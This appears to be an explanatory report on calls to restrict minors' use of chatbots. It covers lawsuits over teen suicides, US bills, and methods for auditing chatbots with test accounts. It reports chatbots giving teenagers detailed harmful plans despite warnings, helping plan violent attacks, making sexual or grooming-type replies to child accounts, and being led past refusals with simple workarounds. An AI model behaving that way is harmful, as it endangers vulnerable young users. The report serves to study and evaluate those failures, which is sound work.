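# Restricting Minors' Use of Chatbots When Safety Commitments Are Not Met

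## Chatbots, minors and the calls for restriction

A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Today's chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce fitting replies. Children use them for homework, for fun, and sometimes for advice they might otherwise seek from a parent or a friend. Since 2025, campaign groups, clinicians, bereaved parents and state officials in the United States have pressed for limits on children's use of chatbots. Some want companies to bar minors (people under 18, unless a law or survey sets another age) from certain chatbots altogether, while others want this only until the companies show that their products are safe for young users.

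A *safety commitment* is a company's statement, agreement or legal duty that its product will protect young users in a stated way. An *access restriction* keeps minors off a whole chatbot service, while a *feature restriction* lets them use the service but removes functions such as role-play or the memory of past conversations. A *pause* is an access restriction that lifts once the company meets stated conditions.

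### General-purpose and companion chatbots

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general-purpose chatbots. A companion chatbot is designed or marketed to act as a friend, partner or character. The best known is Character.AI, where users talk to fictional people, celebrities and anime figures or create their own characters. Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, calls it the most popular companion platform among teenagers.

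Definitions of an AI companion differ. Common Sense Media's survey defines companions by what a user can do with them: talk through feelings, give a digital companion chosen traits, or role-play with a character from a show or game. It excludes homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. The GUARD Act, a US Senate bill to keep minors from chatbots, bases its definition partly on what the chatbot is designed to do. Computer Weekly's *US senators seek to prohibit minors from using AI chatbots* reports that the bill defines an AI companion as any chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like replies and "is designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship or therapeutic talk.

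Neither definition clearly includes or excludes general-purpose products. People confide in ChatGPT regardless of what OpenAI built it for. Google warns parents on its help pages that Gemini "can feel like a human" and advises them to explain to their child that it is a tool, not someone to confide in.

Most large general-purpose services set their minimum age at 13. OpenAI also requires a parent's consent for users between 13 and 18, according to its *Is ChatGPT safe for all ages?* Google lets parents turn on Gemini for younger children through Family Link, its parental-control app. It allows children to manage an account alone from age 13 in most countries, but from 14 in South Korea and Austria and 16 in Bulgaria and Croatia. Meta AI and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, admitted 13-year-olds in late 2025, according to Computer Weekly. In November 2025, Character.AI closed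 open-ended chat to everyone under 18.

These limits do not keep younger children out. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reported that nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, based on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. A survey from that March, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), put chatbot use among 9- to 12-year-olds at 58%. Some of this use is within the rules, since a parent may have switched Gemini on, but most of it probably is not.

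Figures for companionship vary far more. Common Sense Media found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, a figure repeated by many campaigners and in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). Yet in Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), which surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025, only 16% said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys define companionship. A teenager who once role-played with a cartoon character counts towards the 72% but may well not count towards the 12%. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in 16 countries, which found that 33% of respondents had used AI as a companion, but they were aged 15 to 22, so many were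 adults.

### The deaths, the Meta document and the Senate hearing

Two lawsuits brought the issue to national attention. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking regularly with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida that October. Google had rehired Character.AI's two founders in August 2024 and licensed some of the start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

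In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle that case and several others, from families in states including Colorado, Texas and New York. According to Nolan, the filings include neither the terms nor an admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or, for good cause, reopen the case. The settlement did not establish whether a chatbot caused the death, though people often cite the case as proof that one did.

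The second case concerns ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had used it for companionship and mental health support before he died by suicide. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. On the same day, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services.

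OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court response that November, summarized in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The repeated referrals show a safeguard operating, but they also suggest that a referral message may achieve little by itself. Other families have since sued, including the father of a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) found their cases still in progress in San Francisco on 1 December 2026.

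On 14 August 2025, twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters reported that an internal policy document at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document showed what Meta had decided to permit, whereas Garcia and the Raines complained of what a chatbot had written in particular conversations, which a company can call a malfunction or a misreading. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation.

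Hawley then chaired a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism on 16 September 2025, where Garcia and Adam Raine's parents testified. The published record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), also contains a written statement by Dawn Hawkins, chair of the Digital Childhood Alliance. She drew on the Setzer case and the Meta document and asked for age limits, safer design, protection for whistleblowers and more power for the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. She presents the allegations in the lawsuits as established fact, so her statement is better read as advocacy than as a review of the evidence. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act within six weeks of the hearing, and Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat a day later.

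Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, four months after Florida did. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims that its harmful products were safe, with emphasis on what it told parents. The complaints describe the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app as part of a façade.

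### Who asks for what

The day after Character.AI's announcement, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a campaign group in Washington, called on OpenAI, xAI and Meta to follow the company in ending open-ended chats for minors and verifying users' ages. NCOSE's *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (2025) acknowledges that nobody yet knew how well Character.AI's measures would work, but still puts the burden of proof on the companies. It covers general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots.

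Common Sense Media focuses on a narrower set of products and mainly addresses legislators. In 2025, after testers posing as teenagers tried three companion apps, it rated such chatbots "unacceptable" for minors and recommended that no one under 18 use them. Pluribus News' *Safety group to legislators* quotes Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media's head of AI programs, as saying that any existing guardrails were "all too easy to circumvent". At the time, the group was also sponsoring a California bill that would have sorted AI products by their risk to children and banned the riskiest, including companions that encourage "ongoing emotional attachment". Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) repeats that AI companionship is unsafe for anyone under 18.

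Clinicians have made a similar demand on developmental grounds. Psychiatric Times' *Protecting Children From Chatbot Companions* (2025) reprints an open letter that about 1,200 people had signed by December 2025, including dozens of leading figures in psychiatry, according to the article. The signatories ask Congress and other governments to ban companion products for minors. For general-purpose chatbots, they ask only for limits, including long-term memory off by default, no romantic or sexual content, and a handover to a human in a crisis. Chatbots embedded in other services, such as Meta's, would stay off unless a parent opted in.

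In April 2026 the Raines, Garcia and another parent, Mandi Furniss, wrote to the leaders of the Senate's Judiciary and Commerce committees in support of the GUARD Act, and hundreds of others signed the letter. Days earlier Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz had introduced a rival bill, the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to build family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* reports that OpenAI welcomed the Cruz–Schatz bill. In their letter the parents do not name the CHATBOT Act, but they object to proposals that "place most of the burdens on kids and parents". The objection has some merit, because a family account depends on a parent to set it up and monitor it, and the March 2026 survey found that 44% of children had never talked with a parent about using AI safely.

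### "Not until" and "not at this age"

A legislator could easily group conditional and unconditional calls for restriction together, since both would immediately keep some minors off some chatbots. They differ in when those minors could return. A conditional call would let them back once the safety commitments were met, while an unconditional call would keep them off until they were old enough.

NCOSE says the companies must prove their products safe and adds, "Until they can, AI chatbots should be restricted for minors." A company could end the restriction by providing that proof, and a 15-year-old might be back on the service within months. But NCOSE does not say what would count as proof or who would judge it. If OpenAI and NCOSE disagreed about whether OpenAI's safeguards were enough, the restriction could last indefinitely. NCOSE also asks companies to do more than keep their promises,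 because a company that promised very little could keep its word and still sell a product that harms children.

The clinicians' first request is to "ban AI companion products for anyone under 18". That restriction would end only when the user turned 18 or the law changed. In the same letter, the clinicians ask for independent safety tests before any launch, yet a companion chatbot that passed every test would still be closed to a 17-year-old. This follows from their argument that children learn empathy and compromise from the friction of real relationships, and that simulated care displaces those relationships. On that view, a kinder and more reliable companion is no improvement, and might be worse, because a child would find it easier to keep using it.

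Some positions are harder to classify. Common Sense Media based its "unacceptable" rating on tests of particular apps, which suggests that a better app might earn a better rating, but it states its recommendation in terms of age. The parents' letter contains many complaints about how companies behave, but the bill it supports sets an age limit of 18 that would apply however well they behaved.

The two kinds of call also need different evidence. If the attorneys general prove that OpenAI misled parents about safety, they will have a strong argument for keeping minors off ChatGPT until the company fixes the problems. But that would be little evidence of whether a well-run companion chatbot is bad for a 16-year-old, which psychologists would still need to determine even if every company had told the truth.

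A conditional restriction requires several decisions, and their sequence matters. The first is whether there was a breach, which depends on exactly what the company committed itself to and whether the product falls short of it. The second is how much risk young users face, since a company can break a trivial promise or keep a useless one. The size of that risk should determine which chatbots, features and ages the restriction covers. The next decision, which makes sense only once the scope is settled, is whether the company, a regulator, a court or a legislature should act, and whether the law allows it to. Age checks follow, because any rule that treats minors differently from adults needs a way to tell them apart. The last decision is when access returns and who judges that. An unconditional ban is much easier to draft because it needs neither the first decision nor the last. The order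 imposing a pause has to include the terms of return from the day it starts, or the company will have no definite standard to meet and minors won't know when they can expect access again.

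## How to tell whether a safety commitment has been kept

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17. Seven weeks later, Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and called on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them something safe. OpenAI disputed the testing. Anyone judging between the two has to know what OpenAI had committed to and how much a test of a chatbot can prove.

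### How firmly a commitment binds

Marketing claims bind a company least. OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections", but a tester can't refute that claim without knowing how strong the protections were before. An app-store age rating is slightly more definite because it shows parents the age from which the company considers the app suitable. Neither creates much of a contractual obligation, but consumer-protection law forbids misleading claims. In November 2026, Oregon sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026).

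Terms of service are a contract, though the company writes them and many of the duties fall on the user. For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, signed up for ChatGPT as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT never asked them for evidence of the parental permission that its terms require, and the Center calls this "a policy in name only". Read literally, though, the terms make the child responsible for getting permission and don't require OpenAI to check.

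*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2026) compares the terms and privacy policies of three Western romantic chatbot services (Grok's companion Ani, Nomi and Replika) and three Chinese ones (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). All six companies claim to protect minors. The Chinese services check real names and restrict accounts they identify as belonging to minors. On Maoxiang, these accounts cannot comment, share or spend money, and minors whose names have been checked cannot leave the restricted mode until they turn 18. Replika and Nomi state only that their services are for adults and that they may delete underage accounts, without describing how they would find them. Grok allows 13-year-olds to use it and warns that its output may include sexual situations and violence.

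Zhan and colleagues studied documents and did not test whether any of the six companies does what it describes, but a detailed description gives a tester something to check. For example, a tester could register as a minor on Maoxiang and try to post a comment. Nomi's statement describes nothing that could be tested this way. An auditor should also save a dated copy of the terms. Under Grok's terms, a new date at the top of the page is sufficient notice of a change for users worldwide, and the team found that only Grok kept its old versions public.

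A published safety plan is usually more precise. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section on under-18s that rules out claims of consciousness, suggestions that the model has feelings for the user, and first-person sexual or violent role-play. A single reply could breach these rules. But OpenAI presents the document as a statement of intended behaviour and can revise it at any time.

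A commitment made to a regulator or attorney general is harder to withdraw, because an official holds a copy. If it is part of a settlement or court order, breaking it can be enough to bring a penalty. Statutory duties are firmer still, since they apply even to companies that promised nothing. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, ten of them with provisions specifically for minors. The commission favours legislation partly because it believes voluntary commitments by social media companies did little to prevent harm.

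### Turning a promise into a testable claim

Even a binding duty or a promise that sounds specific can be too vague to test. OpenAI tells parents who link their account to a teenager's that they can receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". In August 2026 it added notifications about eating disorders. As worded, the promise is almost impossible to break, because if no alert arrives, OpenAI can say that the situation was not covered.

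To test a safety commitment, an auditor has to specify the account, the trigger, the response, the deadline and the pass rate. For example, the test might read: "A parent has linked to an account registered to a 15-year-old. When the account holder writes in plain words that they intend to kill themselves, the parent receives an alert within an hour in at least 95 of every 100 such conversations."

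The hour is arbitrary. The 95% figure comes from Common Sense Media, which uses it as the minimum for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis because a miss can be fatal, which makes vigilance more important than precision. OpenAI never promised 95%, so a product that scores 90% would fall below Common Sense Media's standard without necessarily breaking OpenAI's commitment. An audit report should keep those two findings separate. Before the test starts, the auditor can ask the company to confirm or correct its reading of the commitment. If the company declines, the fairest substitute is what an ordinary parent would take the announcement to mean.

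On that reading, the alerts failed. Common Sense Media's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversation on sensitive topics. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested the same promise that autumn, and Newsroom America reports that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases.

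### Running a test-account audit

An auditor begins by creating a persona, a fictional child whose age, interests and troubles determine what the test account will talk about. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) is an audit of Character.AI by ParentsTogether Action, a parents' advocacy group, and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns on online child safety. Its researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15, drawing on profiles of real children and on documented conversations. One was Emma, a 13-year-old Star Wars fan with autism and depression who often felt lonely.

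Testers need to give the chatbot a clear signal of age, or the company can argue that it mistook them for adults. The ParentsTogether researchers registered each account with a child's birth date and established the child's age within the first five minutes of each opening conversation. The 12-year-old used an account registered at 13, the site's minimum. When Common Sense Media ran its tests in August 2026, OpenAI was gradually moving teenagers' accounts to the new version, so the testers first confirmed that their accounts had switched.

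Testers can use scripted prompts or talk freely with the chatbot. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote 20 prompts for each of three 13-year-old personas, on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. The ParentsTogether researchers talked freely and sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves. Other people can repeat a scripted test, but free conversation is closer to how a teenager uses the product. With either method, it helps to decide on the questions before seeing any answers. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* listed its questions before the group had tested anything.

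Testers should send each prompt many times, because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may refuse once and comply the next time. They should also test long conversations separately. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) included scenarios, contributed by psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab, in which symptoms emerged over many messages, as they often do with real patients. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often responded suitably to a single explicit message, but got much worse as conversations went on. In a test by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), two chatbot characters eventually supported a user's wish to come off antidepressants and gave the user a personal plan for doing so.

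Two honest auditors are most likely to disagree about how to grade the chatbot's answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate labelled an answer harmful if it "could result in injury or unsafe behavior". A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. The Center recorded warnings separately, so an answer could carry a warning and still count as harmful. This choice affects the result a good deal. The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, and PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) reports that ChatGPT typically warned the user but then gave a detailed plan. Common Sense Media and Stanford also asked whether the chatbot had recognized the danger and taken reasonable steps to prevent harm, so a bland reply to a suicidal teenager could fail their test even if it passed the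 Center's.

Before publishing, the auditor should send the company the transcripts and account details. The company may spot a mistake, such as an account without the protections switched on. It may also block only the exact prompts it has seen, so the auditor should withhold some for a later run.

### What the main audits found

Researchers have repeated this kind of audit on newer models. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN in March 2026, into whether chatbots would help teenagers plan violent attacks. The Center tested ChatGPT again that November to check OpenAI's promises about children.

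| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2025 | GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface; 60 prompts, 20 times each | 638 of 1,200 replies harmful (53%) |
| ParentsTogether Action, 2025 | 50 Character.AI characters; about 50 hours of conversation | 669 harmful replies |
| Common Sense Media with Stanford, November 2025 | Four general-purpose chatbots; 13 mental health conditions | "Unacceptable" for mental health support |
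| The Center with CNN, March 2026, from IBTimes UK | Ten chatbots; 18 scenarios, 720 replies | Eight of the ten assisted |
| Common Sense Media, October 2026 | ChatGPT before and after the teen launch; more than 4,000 prompts | Missed over a quarter of warranted crisis referrals; below 95% on three of five severe harms |
| The Center, November 2026, from Newsroom America | ChatGPT with simulated children | 41% of replies harmful; 82% with simple workarounds |

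None of these figures measures how often teenagers' ordinary conversations go wrong. The ParentsTogether total is the hardest to interpret. It averages one harmful reply every four and a half minutes, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of harmless replies. The researchers also gave each of the 50 characters a 15-minute trial and continued only with the 26 that offered ideas and questions of their own, which probably favoured characters likely to say something alarming. The audit does show that serious failures were easy to find on accounts registered to children. The researchers logged 296 instances of grooming or sexual exploitation, all from characters with adult personas.

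Common Sense Media's October 2026 audit has the best design, because it compares a product with its own earlier version. Testers ran their full set of prompts in July and early August, then ran the same prompts on the same kinds of account after the teen version launched. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual role-play, but some protections got worse. However, OpenAI may have changed the underlying model in the same weeks, in which case the differences could not be attributed to the teen version alone. The institute that did the work takes money from the AI industry, including makers of some products it reviews, and says it keeps complete editorial independence.

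The Center's November figures separate two questions that auditors often conflate. The 41% figure covers replies when a child makes no special effort to get round a refusal, and the 82% figure covers replies when the child does. A company could greatly improve one figure without changing the other.

Audits of this kind can find some products safer than others. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five AI therapy apps across 13 conditions. It rates one of the most popular apps unacceptable but also identifies a safer design.

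### How much a count of failures proves

If an auditor holds 300 independent conversations with a chatbot and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 conversations without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. That rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million such conversations. In general, after *n* conversations without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which is known as the rule of three. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

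If a chatbot fails in 6 of 100 conversations, the best estimate of its failure rate is 6%, with a range of roughly 3% to 12%. That would refute a claim that the chatbot fails less than 1% of the time, but it would not settle whether the chatbot meets a 95% threshold, because a 5% failure rate is within the range.

It takes much less testing to find a breach than to prove compliance. Common Sense Media tested only a dozen or so accounts and got no alerts, but by the rule of three, that is enough to put the chance of an alert on such an account below about 25%, far too low for most parents to say the alerts work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate has said of ChatGPT that the stakes are too high for safeguards "to fail even once", but no number of tests could show that a company meets that standard.

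These calculations assume that the conversations are independent, but repeats of one prompt are not. A model that answers a dangerous question once will probably answer it again, because its training and the wording of the question are the same. In the *Fake Friend* data, each of 60 prompts received 20 replies through the developer interface. Only 36 prompts ever produced a harmful reply, and 638 of their 720 replies (89%) were harmful. All 480 replies to the other 24 prompts were harmless, so the first reply to a prompt usually predicted most of the other 19.

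The 1,200 replies therefore carry no more information than about 80 independent ones. Treating them all as independent would put the harmful share between 50% and 56%. Allowing for the repeated prompts widens that range to about 42% to 64%, and sending the same prompts another thousand times would hardly narrow it. Adding different prompts would narrow it, but the figure would still depend on which ones the researchers chose. Their list included both requests for help hiding an eating disorder and the question of whether steroids make people taller.

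Comparisons between models need the same caution. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the Center compared it with GPT-4o. Futurism reported 63 harmful answers out of 120 (53%) from GPT-5, against 52 (43%) from GPT-4o. If the answers are treated as independent, these results are compatible with anything from GPT-5 being 3 percentage points better to its being 22 points worse. GPT-4o had also scored 53% in the Center's first and larger test. A summary on Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU child-safety site, nevertheless treats the rise from 43% to 53% as evidence that GPT-5 was less safe. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt might give a firmer answer. The retest does show clearly that GPT-5 encouraged longer conversations, since 99% of its replies offered a follow-up.

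### What test accounts miss

Companies change their models without notice, so an audit can be out of date by the time it appears. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the Center and CNN tested chatbots in November and December 2025 and published the results in March. *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* reports that Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models, Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Meta said it had put in an unspecified "fix". These replies could well be true, and running the same 18 scenarios again would test them. Character.AI instead defended its product as it was, pointing to its disclaimers and saying that conversations with its characters are fictional.

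Developers also complain that testers work hard to find loopholes. Robbie Torney's remark to Pluribus News about easily circumvented guardrails was meant to answer this complaint. The complaint is fair when someone treats an audit's failure rate as the risk to an average teenager, who will never send most of these prompts, but it is weaker for safeguards meant to protect a teenager in crisis, who may well keep trying after a refusal.

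Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports OpenAI's objection that the testing in the October 2026 audit did not reflect how its teen safeguards work. The parental alerts give this objection some support. If OpenAI built them to look for a pattern over weeks, a new test account would not trigger them, while a real teenager's older account might. But real teenagers open new accounts too, and a parent who linked one that week would reasonably expect an alert if their child made an explicit statement about suicide.

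Auditors often test chatbots through the developer interface, or API, because it lets them send thousands of prompts automatically, but the app adds its own instructions, filters and account settings. In *Fake Friend*, 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful reply through the API, compared with 45 in the app. The comparison is rough because in the app the researchers tried workarounds and each prompt followed earlier ones in a conversation. More seriously, the Center's account of its method mentions no registered age on the API requests. The much-quoted 53% is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT treated an account registered to a child, and the recorded conversations in the app are better evidence. For *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, korabench's testers avoided this problem by opening 11 apps and using them as a child would, and one app replied "Secret's safe with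 me" to a tester posing as a lonely 10-year-old.

Few testers use a chatbot for weeks, as a teenager might. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined about 47,000 messages between people and Character.AI, Replika or OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They sorted each user's message into one of five states, such as distress about an external event or about the user's own feelings, and each reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. They then used a statistical model to estimate how likely each type of reply was in each state. When users described distress about their own feelings, GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika tended to ask questions, and Character.AI had no dominant type of reply, perhaps because its users talk to so many different characters.

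The team could also track changes in GPT-4.1's responses over time, because 110 people had talked to it weekly for four weeks and it had memory of their earlier sessions. When users described inner distress, the probability of a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week. The probability that GPT-4.1 would set a boundary, push back or refer the user elsewhere rose by about four points a week, though hardly any of that rise was pushback. An auditor who counted only referrals would have recorded an improvement, and an audit that ended after the first week would have missed these changes.

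Chu and colleagues do not examine minors separately, and their participants used a research set-up with minimal instructions, which may differ from the ChatGPT app. The seven types also do not show whether a particular reply was right, because a distressed person sometimes needs a referral. The Replika and Character.AI conversations came from volunteers who chose what to share, so differences between the services may partly reflect who volunteered. The finding about drift is still a good reason to keep some test accounts running for a month or more.

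### Evidence from inside the company

Test accounts cannot show how often a safeguard fails real children, or what the company knew about it. In answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), Torney wrote that the public often learns more about these risks from leaked documents, whistleblowers and outside testing. He wanted platforms to publish anonymized totals of user reports by age group, with resolution rates, response times and emerging patterns of harm. JCOTS also found that commercial chatbots lack incident reporting and independent, verifiable safety tests.

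Incident reports would cover real users, which no audit does, but they would undercount incidents. A child who asks how to hide an eating disorder and gets a useful answer is unlikely to complain. A company that searches diligently for incidents would also report more of them than a careless competitor, so ranking companies by number of reported incidents could penalize the more careful one.

Internal documents are better evidence of intent than test accounts. Meta's internal policy proved things about the company's decisions that no number of test accounts could have, though it did not show how often romantic conversations with children took place. Insiders can describe what managers knew. *Chatbots fail teens planning violence, study finds* (2026) reports that former safety leads at chatbot companies told CNN that the makers know about the risk of violent planning and have the technology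 to stop it, but put rapid development first. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI employees considered alerting the police about the main suspect in a Canadian school shooting and that the company decided against it. Former employees may have grievances, and their knowledge dates from when they left, so an investigator would want documents to support their accounts.

Some of those documents are probably test results similar to those that companies dispute. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that contractors for Meta used fake teenage accounts to try high-risk prompts on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A company that tests its rivals this way would have difficulty arguing that the method is worthless. An official with the power to demand records could ask OpenAI for its own tests of the parental alerts, the number of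 conversations its systems flagged, and the number of alerts it sent.

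## What is known about harm and benefit to young users

Researchers have to study young people themselves to find out how chatbots affect them. Audits measure a chatbot's replies, and company records can show what managers knew, but neither measures the effect on children. So far, researchers have mostly questioned young people only once. Most of the studies that followed people for months, or randomly assigned them to use a chatbot, recruited adults.

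### Case reports and court records

The court cases are unusually informative because chat logs preserve both sides of a conversation word for word. Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI both base their arguments on what he and ChatGPT wrote to each other, but they disagree about what those conversations caused. Journalists have reported other cases. JCOTS cites a New York Times investigation that documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, and the commission found harm among adults as well as minors.

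Such cases show that a harm can occur, but not how often. Depression was common among teenagers before chatbots existed. In a single year, 18% of Americans aged 12 to 17 had a major depressive episode, according to *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. Pew found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. If depression and chatbot use were unrelated, about one teenager in nine (0.64 × 0.18) would still be depressed and use chatbots. Some of them will attempt suicide, and investigators will find chatbot conversations on their phones, so a count of tragedies that involved a chatbot can't show how many the chatbot caused.

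The count also misses cases of both benefit and harm. Parents whose child called a helpline at a chatbot's suggestion have no reason to sue or contact a newspaper, and parents who never unlocked their child's phone may not know there was anything to report. Clinicians also see only some of the cases. In an American Psychological Association survey cited by JCOTS, 35% of psychologists said patients had used chatbots as an additional mental health professional, but psychologists don't meet the teenagers who never seek treatment.

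Individual cases are more useful for suggesting how the harm might happen. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, note that transcripts from the best-known suicide cases contain intimate, highly affirming language, and that the chatbot sometimes agreed with the teenager's negative thoughts. Their experiment, described below, tested part of the idea that this kind of language affects other young people.

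### The Gallup study and loneliness

Gallup conducted its 16-country survey of 15- to 22-year-olds online with a research lab at Boston Children's Hospital and published it in November 2026. The survey had 15,925 respondents, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), a Russian news report. Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names Pinterest in its title, so the social media company probably had some part in the project.

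According to Gault, 82% of respondents had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice, and 33% had used it as a companion. Few seemed enthralled by their AI companions, and in most countries young people were more likely to rate the relationship medium than high or low. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it highly, however, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

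Respondents who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. This result could appear even if chatbots had no effect on loneliness, though news reports often treat it as evidence that they do. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, compared with a quarter of the other 800. That makes 300 users, of whom 100 (33%) are lonely, and 700 non-users, of whom 100 (14%) are lonely. Users are more than twice as likely as non-users to be lonely, although in this example the chatbot has made nobody lonelier.

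The influence could also run the other way, if evenings with a chatbot replace evenings with friends. Or something else could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. One plausible candidate in Gallup's data is the lack of a trusted adult outside the family. This was the characteristic that stood out among respondents with no friendships of any kind, even after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, country and the quality of the relationship with parents. A teenager with nobody to confide in might well be lonely and also talk to a chatbot. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), apparently about the same survey, reports that safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships were more strongly linked to well-being than online habits were.

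Gallup's researchers say they cannot tell which of these explanations is right, and the many smaller surveys that questioned people only once cannot settle it either. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* lists repeated associations between chatbot use and loneliness, social anxiety, depressive symptoms and low self-esteem, but notes that none of them shows whether the distress came before the chatbot use.

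The purpose of use seems to matter. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, describes a study of young adults in which those who used AI for emotional support had more depression and anxiety than others, while those who used it for learning and exploration had less. Among Chinese college students, depression was associated with using AI for companionship but not with using it for learning. Companionship use may do harm that homework help doesn't, or students who are already unhappy may be more likely to turn to AI for comfort, while contented students use it for schoolwork.

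### What minors do on Character.AI

Surveys with fixed answers give little idea of what teenagers mean when they say they use a companion. For *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) spent eight months observing Character.AI's official Discord community, where its users chat with one another. They analysed 4,172 posts in which users introduced themselves and 148 in which minors discussed how they used the product. They collected nearly all of these posts between December 2024 and March 2025, when minors could still hold open-ended chats on Character.AI.

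Half of the users who introduced themselves gave an age between 13 and 17. A third gave no age, so teenagers made up about three quarters of those who gave one. Another 22 users said they were under 13, the site's minimum age. Of the users under 18, 59% had created at least one character.

The minors moved between characters as their favourite shows and games changed, and they rarely described a single artificial best friend. Much of what they described was play. They ran stories with several characters at once, traded insults with a character called Alice the Bully, and staged shootings and kidnappings that they treated as jokes. Some used the role-play as material for fiction, and one teenager's plot grew into three books.

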